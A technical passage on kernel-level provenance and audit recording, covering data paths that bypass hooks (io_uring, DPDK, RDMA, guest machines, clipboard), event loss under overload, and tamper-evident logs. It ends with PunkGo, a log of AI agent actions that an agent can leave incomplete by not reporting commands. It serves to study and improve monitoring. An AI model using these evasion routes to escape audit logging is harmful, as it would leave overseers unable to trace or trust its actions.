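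4. It infers a flow from one stretch to another if the first came earlier, according to the order of the locks, and wrote to a page that the second read.

Threads normally share one set of page permissions, which would make it impossible to tell which thread's access had caused a stop. INSPECTOR therefore runs each thread as a separate process with its own copy of the memory.

This kind of record could remove some of the false pairs for P and Q. If P wrote to M after reading a, released a lock and never wrote to M again, then b and c cannot have reached Q. That leaves (a, x) and (a, y), so precision rises from 1/6 to 1/2. The record would not show whether y depends on what Q read from M, and two unrelated values on the same page would still look connected.

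INSPECTOR also uses Intel Processor Trace, a processor feature that logs the branches a program takes. The trace shows the path the program followed through its code but not the data it handled. If the software that collects the trace falls behind, the trace has gaps.

Thalheim and colleagues tested INSPECTOR on 12 programs, using a machine with eight processor cores. Nine programs took between 1 and 2.5 times as long as usual, and most of their extra time came from processor tracing. The other three slowed down far more. One of them, kmeans, created over 400 threads, each of which INSPECTOR had to run as a process. With 16 threads, the logs ranged from 183 MB to 29.3 GB per program, although compression made them 6 to 37 times smaller. By comparison, the kernel recorders added 2% to 3% to the time for a compilation.

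The method also requires threads to coordinate through the standard library. INSPECTOR does not support programs that synchronize in other ways, such as with a loop that waits for a value in memory to change. Such a loop might never end, because the thread would be reading its own copy of the memory. A hostile program could also restore the page permissions itself, since the INSPECTOR library runs inside the program it observes. That would make it a poor basis for a reference monitor, though Thalheim and colleagues designed INSPECTOR for purposes such as debugging, where nobody has a reason to evade it.

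Byte-level taint tracking gives more detail because it follows labelled bytes through every instruction the program executes. *Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications* notes that this avoids the false dependencies that come from system events but greatly increases running time. With P and Q, byte-level tracking could leave only (a, x) if the tool follows both processes and knows that they share M. It normally follows only copies and calculations, so it can miss implicit flows.

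Record and replay postpones most of this overhead until someone investigates. While the program runs, a tool saves everything that could make a second run differ, including the program's inputs and the points at which the system switches between threads. An investigator can later repeat the run exactly and apply byte-level tracking to the part that interests her, recovering as much as if the tracking had been on from the start. However, the tool has to store the contents of the inputs as well as their names.

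Shared memory makes it difficult to replay a program's execution exactly. When two processors use the same memory at once, the result can depend on which accesses it first, and no system call marks the order. The debugger rr solves this by running all the threads it records on a single processor, one at a time, which considerably slows programs that normally use many processors. The recording must also include every process that can write to the shared memory. If process P writes to shared memory M and process Q reads from it, a recording of Q alone is not enough to reproduce what Q read.

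## Data paths that do not pass through the hooks

When a program maps a file, the kernel sets up the mapping but takes no part in the reads and writes that follow. Data can also bypass a recorder in other ways, and what an investigator can still infer depends on the kernel's role. Sometimes the kernel carries out every transfer, but the request doesn't arrive as a system call. In other cases, it only connects a program to a device or writes blocks to a disk without tracking which files they belong to, and a few flows don't need the kernel at all.

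### io_uring

io_uring, which Linux has had since 2019, lets a program give the kernel many requests without making a system call for each one. The program and the kernel share two queues in memory, one for requests and one for results. Suppose the agent's script uses io_uring to read customers.csv:

1. The script makes a system call to create the queues.
2. It writes a request to open the file into the first queue, and later a request to read from it.
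3. It makes a system call to tell the kernel that requests are waiting. If the script has asked for a kernel thread that keeps checking the queue, it can skip this call.
4. The kernel carries out each request and puts the result in the second queue.

A system call recorder can log steps 1 and 3, but those calls contain neither the file's name nor the type of request. eAudit, which records system calls, lost no entries in the tests by Houssel and colleagues, but their workloads (a Python web server, PostMark and repeated runs of a small program) used ordinary system calls, so the result doesn't extend to io_uring.

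LSM hooks are better placed because, in the kernel source, io_uring's file read and write functions call the same checking function as the ordinary system calls, and that function runs the LSM hook for reads and writes. A recorder that uses this hook can therefore log both the script's read and the file it read.

The entry may name the wrong process. A process can register its credentials with a pair of queues, and any other process with access to the queues can then submit requests under those credentials. Hi-Fi identifies processes by their credentials. If process P registers its credentials and process Q uses them to read a file, a recorder built like Hi-Fi would log a read by P, although the data went to Q.

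*Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring* (Moore, 2021) proposed new hooks for this situation. One runs when a request uses registered credentials, and another runs when a process asks for a kernel thread to check the queue. A recorder can use the first to learn that Q is acting under P's credentials. But if a kernel thread picks up the requests, the hook runs in that thread, and the recorder can't use it to identify the process that submitted them. An investigator then has to treat every process with access to the queues as a possible reader.

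Linux 5.16 added the hooks. According to the merge request quoted in Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16*, they cover "some of the more unusual io-uring features". This is consistent with the source code, where ordinary reads and writes already passed through a hook.

io_uring also makes it harder to determine when a flow ends. The algorithm by Georget and colleagues requires the end time of each flow, and their implementation for Linux 4.7 treats a read as finished when its system call returns. With io_uring, the call can return before the data arrives. A version for current kernels would have to keep the flow open until the kernel puts the result in the completion queue.

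### What Linux's audit system records

Linux's built-in audit system covers less of io_uring than the LSM hooks do. Moore added a type of audit entry for io_uring operations and a flag that exempts an operation from auditing. He warned developers to be very careful not to exempt security-relevant operations. In the kernel source that Android publishes, 33 of io_uring's 65 operations have the flag, including the ones that read and write files. The system does audit opening, closing, renaming and deleting files, and connecting to another machine.

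This division is usually enough for access control. For provenance, an investigator has to assume that the script read every file it opened for reading, and that it could have done so at any time until it closed the file. She may not know when the file was closed. The example entry in Moore's patch, which records the closing of a file, gives the process, the user and the result but doesn't identify the file. With entries like that, she has to assume that each file stayed open until the process ended. Moore had not settled what an entry should contain, and a comment in his code reads "What do we log here?"

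Choosing which operations to exempt also requires judgement. Briggs proposed auditing an operation that advises the kernel how a program will use a file, because that operation could truncate the file. The same proposal exempted a similar operation that affects only memory. Android's published source code exempts both.

io_uring later gained a way to pass commands directly to a device driver, at first without an LSM hook. Chamberlain, in *lsm,io_uring*, added a hook that lets security modules inspect these commands or at least reject them. Moore (2022), in *selinux*, then added a permission that controls which programs may send such commands to which devices. A recorder could use the same hook, but it would need to understand each device's commands to distinguish a read from a write.

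Georget and colleagues' analysis of hook coverage could not have considered any of these operations, because io_uring did not exist in Linux 4.3.

### Devices under a program's direct control

Some networking and storage software removes the kernel from the data path altogether, usually for speed. The Data Plane Development Kit (DPDK) does this for network cards, and the Storage Performance Development Kit (SPDK) does it for solid-state drives. In outline, the arrangement works like this:

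1. An administrator takes the device away from its ordinary kernel driver and makes it available to a program.
2. The program opens a file that represents the device and maps the device's control registers into its own memory.
3. The program asks the kernel to let the device use part of the program's memory. The kernel configures the IOMMU, a hardware unit that confines the device to that part.
4. The program writes a list of transfers into the memory they share, and the device copies the data directly.

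LSM hooks run when the program opens the device file, maps it or sends it a control request. Pohly and colleagues' list of Hi-Fi's hooks includes the one for mapping but not the one for control requests, so Hi-Fi's log could show that a program had mapped the device, but not which memory the program had shared. No hook runs at step 4, regardless of how much data the device copies.

DPDK's packets never enter a socket buffer, the controlled data type that holds network data, so LPM's definition of completeness doesn't cover their transfer. LPM's record could therefore be complete under that definition and still contain none of the machine's DPDK traffic.

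Bates and colleagues also require LPM to monitor every network message that the machine sends or receives. LPM signs outgoing packets in the kernel's network code, which DPDK traffic bypasses, so DPDK packets leave unsigned. The missing signature can help an investigator if the receiving machine keeps its own record. If the investigator knows that the sending machine should sign every packet, an unsigned packet suggests that the data left by another path or that something removed the signature on the way.

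On the sending machine, a conservative capture system can treat the device as a mapped file. It logs when the program gains and loses control of the device, and readers of the log assume that data could flow in both directions throughout that period. CamFlow's rule for shared states would then link everything the program received to the device, and the device to everything the program sent. This approach relies on an IOMMU to limit which memory the device can reach. Without one, the device might be able to reach any memory in the machine, so linking it to one program would not be enough.

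The assumption can still be very broad. Suppose a program reads 200 files and then sends each to one of 50 other machines, making 200 real pairs of file and destination. With ordinary sockets and a recorder that logs addresses, the reader infers 200 × 50 = 10,000 pairs, so precision is 2%. With DPDK, the record doesn't contain the addresses, so if the network has room for 65,534 machines, the reader has to infer about 13.1 million pairs, and precision falls to 0.0015%. The reader can tell that any of the 200 files may have left the machine, but knows almost nothing about where they went.

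With storage, the false dependencies accumulate because a drive keeps its contents after a program ends. Suppose ten programs use the same drive through SPDK, one after another. Each reads ten ordinary files at the start and writes ten ordinary files at the end, and none uses data that another left on the drive. If the programs had not used the drive, the reader would infer 100 input-output pairs per program, or 1,000 in total. If the drive is recorded as a single shared object, each program's outputs may also depend on the inputs of every earlier program, so she infers 5,500 pairs.

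### Remote memory and accelerators

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) extends shared memory across a network. A program on machine A registers part of its memory with the network card and gives a program on machine B a key to it. B's card can then read or write that memory through A's card without A's processor taking part. A's kernel handles the registration and can check some permissions when the programs set up the connection, but it doesn't handle the individual transfers.

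Hi-Fi's way of joining two machines' logs doesn't work for an RDMA read, because the read has no matching pair of system calls and neither log would contain an entry for the transfer. The logs could instead show when the connection and the memory registration began and ended. While both were in place, an investigator would treat the registered memory as shared between the two programs, with data able to flow in any direction the permissions allow. To find chains of flows, she would also need a common order for events on the two machines.

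Accelerators such as graphics processors have their own memory. A program normally obtains some of this memory through a kernel driver and then queues commands for the accelerator. On some systems, it can submit these commands without a system call. The kernel may log which programs use the accelerator and how much of its memory they have, but these logs don't show which data a command copied or combined.

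If several programs use one accelerator, a reader of the provenance record has to decide whether data could pass between them. The driver and the hardware are supposed to keep the programs' memory separate unless the programs explicitly share it. A reader who relies on this separation can treat each program's share of the accelerator as a separate object, but then the accelerator and its driver become part of the trusted computing base. Otherwise, the reader has to link every program that uses the accelerator to every later one. Some accelerators can also exchange data directly with network cards or drives, so a record that covers only the exchanges between programs and the accelerator could miss where the data went next.

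### Writes beneath the file layer

Programs normally use the files on a disk, but a program with enough privilege can also open the whole disk as a device and read or write its blocks. The tool that creates a file system does this, which is why Pohly and colleagues needed pbang to add the missing entries for files afterwards.

The kernel does handle these writes, and Hi-Fi records reads and writes of device files. What is missing is the connection to the files that the blocks contain. Suppose an administrator restores a disk from a saved image, and a script then reads a file from it:

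```
1  [b1]  exec   restore /srv/backup.img /dev/sdb1
2  [b1]  read   /srv/backup.img
3  [b1]  write  /dev/sdb1
4  [b2]  exec   mount /dev/sdb1 /data
5  [b3]  read   /data/customers.csv
```

The contents of customers.csv came from backup.img, but no entry shows anyone creating the file or writing to it. The file and the device have different inodes, so entries 3 and 5 have no identifier in common. Hi-Fi's list also has no hook for mounting a file system. The investigator can connect the two entries only because Hi-Fi logs program arguments, and those in entry 4 happen to include both the device and the directory. Running pbang after the restoration would not supply the missing connection.

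A conservative analysis can treat a write to the device as a write to every file on it, and a read of the device as a read of every file. The number of false dependencies this creates depends on the program. A backup tool that copies the whole device does read every file, so the assumption is accurate. A repair tool that changes a few blocks on a disk with 100,000 files may affect only one or two of them, in which case nearly all the inferred flows are false.

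Direct access to disk devices is easier to block than most of these paths. Ordinary users normally can't open the devices, and an access-control policy can restrict access to a short list of tools, even for administrators. The reader then needs the conservative assumption only for those tools. Recent versions of Linux can also refuse writes to a disk device while one of its file systems is in use.

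### Guest machines

A virtual machine, or guest, runs its own kernel inside a host computer. The guest's disk is often a single large file on the host. When a program in the guest writes report.txt, the guest's kernel turns this into changes to blocks on what appears to be a disk, and a process on the host makes the changes to the image file. If the agent's script ran in a guest, the host's log might look like this:

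```
1  [v1]  read   /vm/guest.img
2  [v1]  write  /vm/guest.img
3  [v1]  write  virtual network device
```

These entries can be complete for the host and still leave out the script, customers.csv and report.txt. A reader can infer that anything in the image or the guest's memory may have reached the network. If the image contains 100,000 files, each is a possible source for every packet. Containers don't have this problem, because their operations pass through the host kernel's hooks.

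The natural remedy is a second recorder in the guest's kernel. The host's record shows which guest used the network, and the guest's record shows which of its programs and files were involved. An investigator must match the two records, for example by network address and time, and needs a reason to trust the guest's kernel. Bates and colleagues use a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip, to prove that a physical machine started with the expected kernel. They note that the Xen virtualisation system can do something similar with a virtual version of the chip.

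A recorder in the guest has the same limits as one on any other machine. If the host gives the guest direct control of a network card, neither kernel handles the individual transfers, and both records contain only the setup.

### Timing and caches

LPM cannot observe timing and cache channels, a limitation that Bates and colleagues point out is common among security systems. A processor keeps recently used data in its cache because reaching main memory takes longer. Programs that share a cache compete for space in it, so one program's activity can change how long another's memory accesses take. The second program may learn something about the first by measuring these times. Neither program needs to make a system call for this, and the first may not be cooperating.

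A conservative assumption is of little use here. The reader of a record can limit the assumed RDMA flows to programs that set up a connection, but programs can affect each other's timing without any setup. The reader would have to connect every program to every other program that ran on the machine at the same time. With 200 concurrent processes, that makes 39,800 ordered pairs, regardless of what the processes did. A recorder's developers can more usefully exclude these channels from the guarantee, as Bates and colleagues do, and an administrator can put programs that must not influence each other on separate hardware.

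### The clipboard

Copied and pasted data do pass through the kernel. On a Linux desktop that uses the Xorg window system, programs exchange clipboard data through a central server that also handles their windows, keystrokes and mouse movements. A kernel recorder can log the messages to and from this server but can't tell which ones carry copied text, so LPM has to count every file opened for reading as a possible source.

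Suppose ten programs have each opened 20 files, and a user copies a paragraph from one file into an email. The record lists 200 possible sources for the paragraph, but only one is real, so precision is 0.5%. No flow is missing, but an investigator who wants to know whether the email contains customer data learns only that customers.csv was one of the 200 files.

Bates and colleagues list several window systems that apply access control to copy and paste, including Trusted Solaris and a version of the X window system that works with SELinux. For provenance, the window system would have to report which program copied the data and which pasted it. As with mogrify, the reader would have to trust it to report every transfer. Even a correct report would identify the program that supplied the paragraph but might not identify the file. If that program had 20 files open, the reader would still have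 20 possible sources unless the program also reported its own data flows.

### Remedies

An administrator can close some of these paths, but may lose the speed or functions they provide. Recording a path as an open channel keeps the provenance complete but introduces false dependencies. Capture in the device or the guest can restore the detail, but the investigator then has to trust another component.

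| Path | What the host can record | What is missing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| io_uring reads and writes | At LSM hooks, the operation and the file; at the system-call layer, only the use of io_uring | Sometimes the process that made the request, and the time the data arrived | Record at LSM hooks and log completion, or disable io_uring |
| io_uring device commands | The command and the device | The command's meaning, unless the recorder can interpret it | Deny the commands, or treat the device as an open channel |
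| DPDK and SPDK | When a program gains and loses control of the device | Each transfer, with its destination or location on the drive | Deny direct control, record an open channel, or capture in the device or network |
| RDMA | Connections and registered memory | Each remote read and write | Deny RDMA, record an open channel, or capture in the network card |
| Accelerator memory | Which programs use the accelerator, and their memory allocations | Which data each command used | Allow one program at a time, record an open channel, or capture in the driver or device |
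| Writes to a raw disk | Reads and writes of the device | Which files changed | Limit access to named tools, and treat their writes as affecting every file |
| Guest machine | Use of the disk image and network | The guest's processes and files | Capture in the guest, or treat the whole guest as one process |
| Timing and caches | Which programs ran at the same time | The flow itself | Exclude these channels from the guarantee, and use separate hardware where they matter |
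| Clipboard | Messages to and from the window system | Which program and file supplied the copied data | Capture in the window system and the programs, or disable copying between programs |

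## Records lost or altered after capture

A hook runs inside the kernel during an operation, but investigators read the record from disk, where a separate program may have written it seconds later. Delivery completeness requires every event generated at a hook to reach storage, so it depends on every step between the hook and the disk. Records can still be altered or deleted after they reach the disk.

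### From the hook to the disk

Suppose the agent's script reads customers.csv on a machine with Hi-Fi:

1. The hook runs, and the security module builds an entry from the process's label, the file's identifier and the type of operation.
2. The module copies the entry into a buffer in kernel memory.
3. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs next on each processor core, gives the recorder a turn. The recorder is an ordinary program outside the kernel.
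4. The recorder reads the entry from the buffer, which Linux presents to it as a file.
5. The recorder writes the entry to a disk or sends it to another machine.

The buffer is a relay, a standard Linux facility made up of a ring of blocks. After filling the last block, the kernel starts again with the first. The relay keeps its contents when the recorder crashes, so a crash loses nothing if the recorder is running again before the buffer fills. Pohly and colleagues configured Linux to restart the recorder automatically.

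The relay's size is fixed when the kernel creates it. Pohly and colleagues let the administrator choose the size at startup and recommend making it large enough that it never fills. They say the module can react when it is about to overwrite entries the recorder has not read, but they don't specify how.

LPM's kernel compilation generated 3.7 GB of entries in 614 seconds, or about 6 MB per second. At that rate, the buffer would need to hold roughly 60 MB to cover a recorder that stopped for ten seconds. This rate is an average, so a burst of activity would fill the buffer sooner.

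Until step 5 is finished, the entry exists only in memory, and a power failure would erase it.

CamFlow has a separate relay file for each processor core, so a program that analyses the record as it arrives has to merge several streams, and related entries can arrive out of order. Pasquier and colleagues hold each link for a fixed time before processing it, assuming that everything leading up to it will have arrived by then. If one stream falls further behind than that, a query could process the script's network message before the script's read of customers.csv and raise no alarm, even if the stored record is complete.

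### When entries arrive faster than they leave

Let a be the rate at which entries enter the buffer, d the rate at which the recorder can remove them, and B the number the buffer can hold. If a stays below d, the buffer never fills. If a is greater than d, the buffer gains a − d entries every second, so starting from empty:

```
time until loss begins     =  B / (a − d)
share of entries lost      =  (a − d) / a      from then on
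```

Suppose entries arrive at a rate a of 1,000,000 per second, the buffer drains at a rate d of 600,000 per second, and it holds one million entries. It fills in 1,000,000 / 400,000 = 2.5 seconds. After that, 400,000 of every million arriving entries, or 40%, do not fit in the buffer.

A two-second burst would lose no entries. A ten-second burst would generate ten million entries and lose three million, or 30%. Doubling the buffer would delay the first loss to five seconds into the burst, but 40% of the entries generated after that would still be lost.

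The drain rate depends partly on what the recorder does with each entry. Bates and colleagues observed up to 400,000 events per second with a recorder that compresses LPM's entries into a file. A second recorder, which builds a queryable graph in memory, handled a little over 150,000. With a million entries arriving per second and the same buffer, the first recorder would start losing entries after 1.7 seconds and then lose 60% of those arriving. The second would start after 1.2 seconds and lose 85%. These speeds come from 2015 hardware, but a recorder that does more work per entry will still have less capacity for bursts.

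Entries can be lost sooner when each core has its own buffer. If the million places are divided equally among eight cores, each buffer holds 125,000 entries. If one core generates all the entries and the recorder drains its buffer at 600,000 per second, that buffer fills in about 0.3 seconds while the other seven are empty.

Losing 40% of the entries can make far more than 40% of the record useless, because an investigator needs several entries to trace one flow. In the agent's record, the investigator needs four entries to connect the agent to the customer data and the server: the two program starts, the read of customers.csv and the network message. If each entry had an independent 60% chance of surviving, the chance that all four survived would be 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

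In practice, losses cluster in time, so an average loss rate over a whole day can hide an hour with no record. *No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2027) describes a trial in which the monitoring tool Sysdig lost nearly 100% of events during some periods. Everything the team did on the machine during those periods was missing from the resulting graph.

### When the buffer is full

There are four things a monitor can do when it has no room for an entry. With the rates above, and a program whose work generates ten million entries over ten seconds, they have these effects:

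| Policy | Effect on the record | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the operation | Nothing that took place is missing | Up to 400,000 requests per second fail once the buffer is full |
| Make the program wait | Nothing is missing | The work takes 15 seconds instead of 10 |
| Drop the new entry | Three million entries are missing, all from after the buffer filled | None |
| Overwrite the oldest entry | About as many are missing, including some from before the buffer filled | None |

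LPM is designed to refuse an operation it cannot record, even though this lets an attacker halt the machine by exhausting its resources. When the buffer is full, LPM can refuse the operation only if the module notices that its write to the buffer failed.

Refusing operations also protects an entry only until it reaches the buffer. If the disk is full when the recorder tries to save entries it has already taken from the relay, the kernel cannot refuse the corresponding operations because it has already allowed them. To prevent such losses, the kernel would have to delay each operation until the disk confirmed the write, which would make many operations much slower.

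A monitor that refuses operations when the buffer is full must still allow the recorder to work, or the buffer would never empty. Hi-Fi still logs the recorder's significant changes to the file system, so if the recorder had to create a new log file while the buffer was full, a monitor with no exception for the recorder could refuse the operation needed to empty the buffer.

The kernel can't make the program wait at every point where a hook might run. Some kernel code runs while handling a device interrupt, or in a section that has to finish without giving up the processor, and waiting there can freeze the machine.

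Most recorders drop entries to keep the machine running at full speed. Mao and colleagues conclude that nearly all modern provenance systems lose events under heavy load. A busy web server can produce such a load, and anyone who can run programs on the machine can create it deliberately. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) call this the "super producer threat" in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*. In the slides for the paper, Jiang (2023) concludes that a super producer can either disable existing recorders or paralyse the whole system. The first outcome corresponds to dropping entries and the second to refusing operations.

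### NoDrop: each program handles its own entries

In an ordinary recorder, one program processes the entries from all the others, so a single busy program can use up the shared capacity. Jiang and colleagues' system, NoDrop, gives each thread its own resources for processing and storing entries. When a thread's buffer is full, NoDrop makes the process run extra code to empty it. A program that generates a million entries per second therefore has to spend its own time handling them. This slows the program until it generates entries only as fast as it can process them, and leaves other programs' entries unaffected.

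NoDrop eliminates losses without more overhead than Sysdig, an established tool that drops entries. Jiang reports that NoDrop's overhead on applications was on average 6.30% lower than Sysdig's across eight hardware configurations.

The extra code runs inside the program that NoDrop is observing, where a hostile program could interfere with it. To prevent this, NoDrop relies on Intel's Memory Protection Keys, which restrict access to parts of a process's memory, so it works only on processors with that feature. It also supports only an old kernel, Linux 4.15. Mao and colleagues, whose system competes with NoDrop, argue that on current kernels its design would have to wait for other code at a point where waiting is unsafe and could cause deadlocks or crashes. They didn't run NoDrop because it doesn't work with the kernel they used.

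### eAudit: faster capture

eAudit, which Sekar, Kimm and Aich published in 2024, was the recorder that lost nothing in the tests by Houssel and colleagues. Mao and colleagues group it with another system, HardLog, and describe the two designs as relying on encoding, multiple buffers and giving some events priority over others.

A more compact encoding raises both B and d, because the same memory holds more entries and the recorder has fewer bytes to move. Priorities can spare the entries an investigator is most likely to need, such as program starts, though other entries are still lost. Neither measure helps if the scheduler doesn't give the recorder enough time to run.

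### Venus: changing the scheduler

Mao and colleagues start with the scheduler. Their system, Venus, first appeared in October 2025, and the version described here is due at the EuroSys conference in April 2027. Linux's default scheduler is designed to share processor time fairly, so a recorder competing with hundreds of busy processes gets roughly the same share as each of them, even though it has to process the entries from all of them.

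Venus replaces the default scheduler and places each task in one of four queues. The main queue has no restrictions, and the recorder is always in it. Each of the other three has a waiting time, and Venus runs a task from that queue only if at least that much time has passed since the last one. When a processor core is free, Venus calculates for each of these queues:

h = time since the queue last ran / its waiting time

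Venus picks the restricted queue with the highest h among those that have a task ready and an h of at least 1. For instance, a queue with a waiting time of 2 that last ran 3 time slots ago (h = 1.5) goes before a queue with a waiting time of 8 that last ran 10 slots ago (h = 1.25). If no restricted queue qualifies, Venus runs a task from the main queue. Putting a program in a queue with a long waiting time therefore limits how many entries it can generate and leaves more time for the recorder.

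A small neural network chooses the queue for each task. Its inputs are 11 measurements, including how many events the task generates, how many of them the recorder has lost and how much space remains in the buffer. Mao and colleagues trained it by trial and error on a machine in everyday use, with a reward after each decision:

```
reward = −(events lost / events generated)  +  C / (C + C′ + 1)
```

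C is the number of idle time slots before the task ran, and C′ is the number before its next run. The first term penalises lost events. On its own, it would train the network to put every program in the slowest queue, so the second term rewards keeping the processor busy.

### How many events the recorders lost

Mao and colleagues ran eight benchmarks with Sysdig and with eAudit, on a virtual machine with eight processor cores. Both recorders observed the same 80 system calls. The team tested four schedulers, which were the default, Venus, LAVD and Rusty. Only two benchmarks caused losses, one that scans a directory tree with many processes at once and one that runs the Nginx web server. Each generated over a million system calls per second.

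| Scheduler | File scan, Sysdig | File scan, eAudit | Web server, Sysdig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux default | 39.34% | 0% | 5.9% |
| LAVD | 98.53% | 15.11% | 51.42% |
| Rusty | 98.54% | about the same as LAVD | 52.93% |
| Venus | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of scheduler affected the results as much as the choice of recorder. eAudit had a clean result with the default scheduler but not with LAVD, so testing a recorder with one scheduler doesn't guarantee the same result with another.

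The event rate alone doesn't predict losses either. In a separate test, a loop made trivial reads and writes at increasing speed. With the default scheduler, Sysdig lost nothing until about 4.0 million events per second, several times the rate of system calls in the file scan. The number of processes competing with the recorder seems to matter more than how fast any one of them runs.

Venus slows some workloads. On the two demanding benchmarks, running Sysdig took 49% longer on average under Venus than under the default scheduler. Part of the extra time went to recording events that Sysdig skipped under the default scheduler, so the two runs did not do equal work. Across all the benchmarks, Mao and colleagues report that Venus was 3.42% faster than the default. But when two processes exchanged messages through a pipe, each waiting for the other's reply, each exchange under Venus took 2.2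 times as long with Sysdig and nearly 20 times as long with eAudit, though still under 0.3 milliseconds.

Programs that generate many events can also lose processor time when another program causes an overload. When Nginx was running at full load in the background, the Redis database received 98% less processor time than under the default scheduler. An administrator might regard that as an outage, even though the record has no gaps.

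### Why Venus's result is not a guarantee

Mao and colleagues state that Venus doesn't formally guarantee completeness. They prove that every task will eventually run, but this doesn't show that every entry is kept. To prove that no entry is ever lost, they would need an upper limit on how many entries the programs can generate in total between two turns of the recorder, and a lower limit on how many the recorder removes in each turn. The waiting times could help establish the first limit if every busy program were in the right queue, but the neural network chooses the queue, and nobody has proved that it always chooses correctly.

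Mao and colleagues trained a version of the network without the measurements of the recorder and its buffer. It prevented losses in training, with 50 processes scanning files, but lost 55.46% of events with 288. A version with only one restricted queue also trained successfully but then lost up to 60.29%. The full version passed every test, but the tests covered one machine and two recorders. The researchers recommend recalibrating Venus for each new host or recorder and note that they haven't examined database servers or computing clusters.

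Venus also treats all events as equally important. If losses did occur, the network would not prioritize the record of a program starting over the record of one of a million reads.

### The trusted computing base

Everything so far assumes that the recorder and the kernel work as their developers intended. An attacker who controls either can omit or invent entries. Bates and colleagues define LPM's trusted computing base as the kernel mechanisms that capture provenance, the recorder, and the storage behind it, but they also have to trust the rest of the kernel. They protect this base in two stages.

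The first stage establishes which software the machine has started. It uses the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which has registers that software can add to but not set freely:

1. When the machine is switched on, a small piece of trusted code computes a hash of the next component before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes.
2. The TPM combines this hash with the register's current value and stores the result. With H as the hash function, the new value is H(old value, hash of the component).
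3. Each component does the same for the one after it, up to the kernel.
4. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) then hashes programs before they start, including the recorder.
5. The TPM signs the register values, so that someone on another machine can compare them with the values for approved software.

Bates and colleagues add Intel's Trusted Boot, which stops the machine from starting with a modified kernel. Without it, a modified kernel would start, and the only sign of the change would be wrong values in the registers.

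These measurements, like the fingerprint check on mogrify, can't detect an attacker taking over a program after it starts. The second stage is therefore an SELinux policy that restricts what programs can do while the machine is running. Bates and colleagues wrote an extra 135-line module to stop other programs from interfering with LPM's recorder and storage.

Bates and colleagues conclude that an attacker could disable LPM only by restarting the machine with a different kernel. This is true as long as SELinux works, but SELinux is part of the kernel, so a flaw that lets a program run its own code there would let it switch off both SELinux and LPM. They also accept that an attacker might compromise the kernel after installation through its interactions with programs, so their conclusion depends on the SELinux policy blocking every such route.

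The Hi-Fi paper makes a narrower promise. It claims that Hi-Fi maintains the fidelity of its collection under any compromise outside the kernel, but that an attacker inside the kernel can tamper with the collector. This promise covers only collection. An attacker with administrator rights can't forge an entry at the hook without breaking into the kernel, but Hi-Fi's recorder is an ordinary process, and so is whatever writes to the disk. If the attacker can stop the recorder or edit its files, records that were collected accurately can still be lost or altered.

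### Storage that nobody can rewrite

Pohly and colleagues suggest protecting entries made before a kernel break-in with write-once storage, which accepts new data but never changes or deletes old data. This suits provenance because a finished entry never has to change. In one of their examples, an administrator sends each entry to a separate, append-only server, so that someone who takes over the web server can't rewrite its history.

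The protection begins when the entry arrives. In the overload example, the full buffer holds a million entries and drains at 600,000 per second, so each entry waits about 1.7 seconds. An attacker who gains control of the kernel during that time can alter the entries still waiting, which may include those that show how she got in. A recorder that keeps up with its load therefore also leaves less of the record exposed.

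Write-once storage also preserves false entries. An attacker who has taken over the kernel can send the server any entries she likes, so the investigator has to use other evidence to work out when the record stopped being reliable.

### Capture from outside the kernel

*HProve* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2019) moves the recorder out of the kernel's reach by placing it in a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The recorder observes a guest machine from there, so the guest's kernel is no longer part of the trusted computing base. Wang and colleagues argue that a hypervisor is easier to trust because it generally has less code.

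HProve records the guest's execution so that an investigator can replay it. During the replay, it monitors the system call table, a list in kernel memory of the addresses of the functions that handle each system call. Malware in the kernel often replaces an address with that of its own function, for example to hide certain files from directory listings. On a 64-bit Linux 3.2 kernel, the table has only 312 entries to monitor. When something writes to an entry, HProve traces back through the functions that led to the write until it reaches the point where the malware entered the kernel.

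In tests, HProve correctly identified how each of 12 real kernel malware samples had behaved. The prototype detects only changes to the system call table. Wang and colleagues expect to extend it to malware that changes other kernel data, and they leave attacks on the hypervisor out of scope.

HProve mainly complements a recorder such as LPM. An investigator can use HProve to find when a module took over the kernel, and LPM's entries from before then to find which program loaded the module. To follow ordinary files after the takeover, she would need a hypervisor-level recorder that reconstructs every read and write from the guest's memory, which HProve's prototype doesn't attempt.

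### Logs that reveal changes

When nobody can prevent changes to a log, cryptography can at least reveal them. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the latest entry and the previous hash, much as in the TPM's registers. For the agent's six entries, e₁ to e₆:

```
h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
...
h₆ = H(h₅, e₆)
```

If someone deletes e₃, the read of customers.csv, anyone who recalculates the chain gets a different final value and knows that the log has changed. But the attacker can also recalculate the chain, and if h₆ is stored only on her machine, she can replace it with the new value. She could also delete e₆ and present h₅ as the final value. So the investigator needs a copy of h₆ from somewhere the attacker can't reach.

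A Merkle tree serves the same purpose but makes single entries quicker to check. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, covers the whole log. Proving that an entry is in a log of 10,000 takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order.

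*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system that logs the actions of AI agents in a Merkle tree. Its central program is called a kernel but runs as an ordinary process. In one test, Zhang logged five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The altered entry no longer matched the tree's root. Someone with administrator rights could rebuild the whole tree, and Zhang excludes this attacker from the guarantees. Zhang writes that defending against such an attacker would require publishing the root somewhere else and, for hardware protection, running PunkGo in an isolated area of the processor that can prove to outsiders which software it contains. PunkGo doesn't yet run in such an area.

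PunkGo also illustrates that a Merkle tree can't reveal whether an action was left out of the log or reported falsely. In another test of 20 actions, PunkGo logged the 15 it permitted and rejected the other five, which broke the agent's rules, without logging them. The agent, rather than PunkGo, runs each command and then reports it, and PunkGo checks the format of the report but not whether it is true. If the agent never reports a command, the log omits it and every proof still succeeds.

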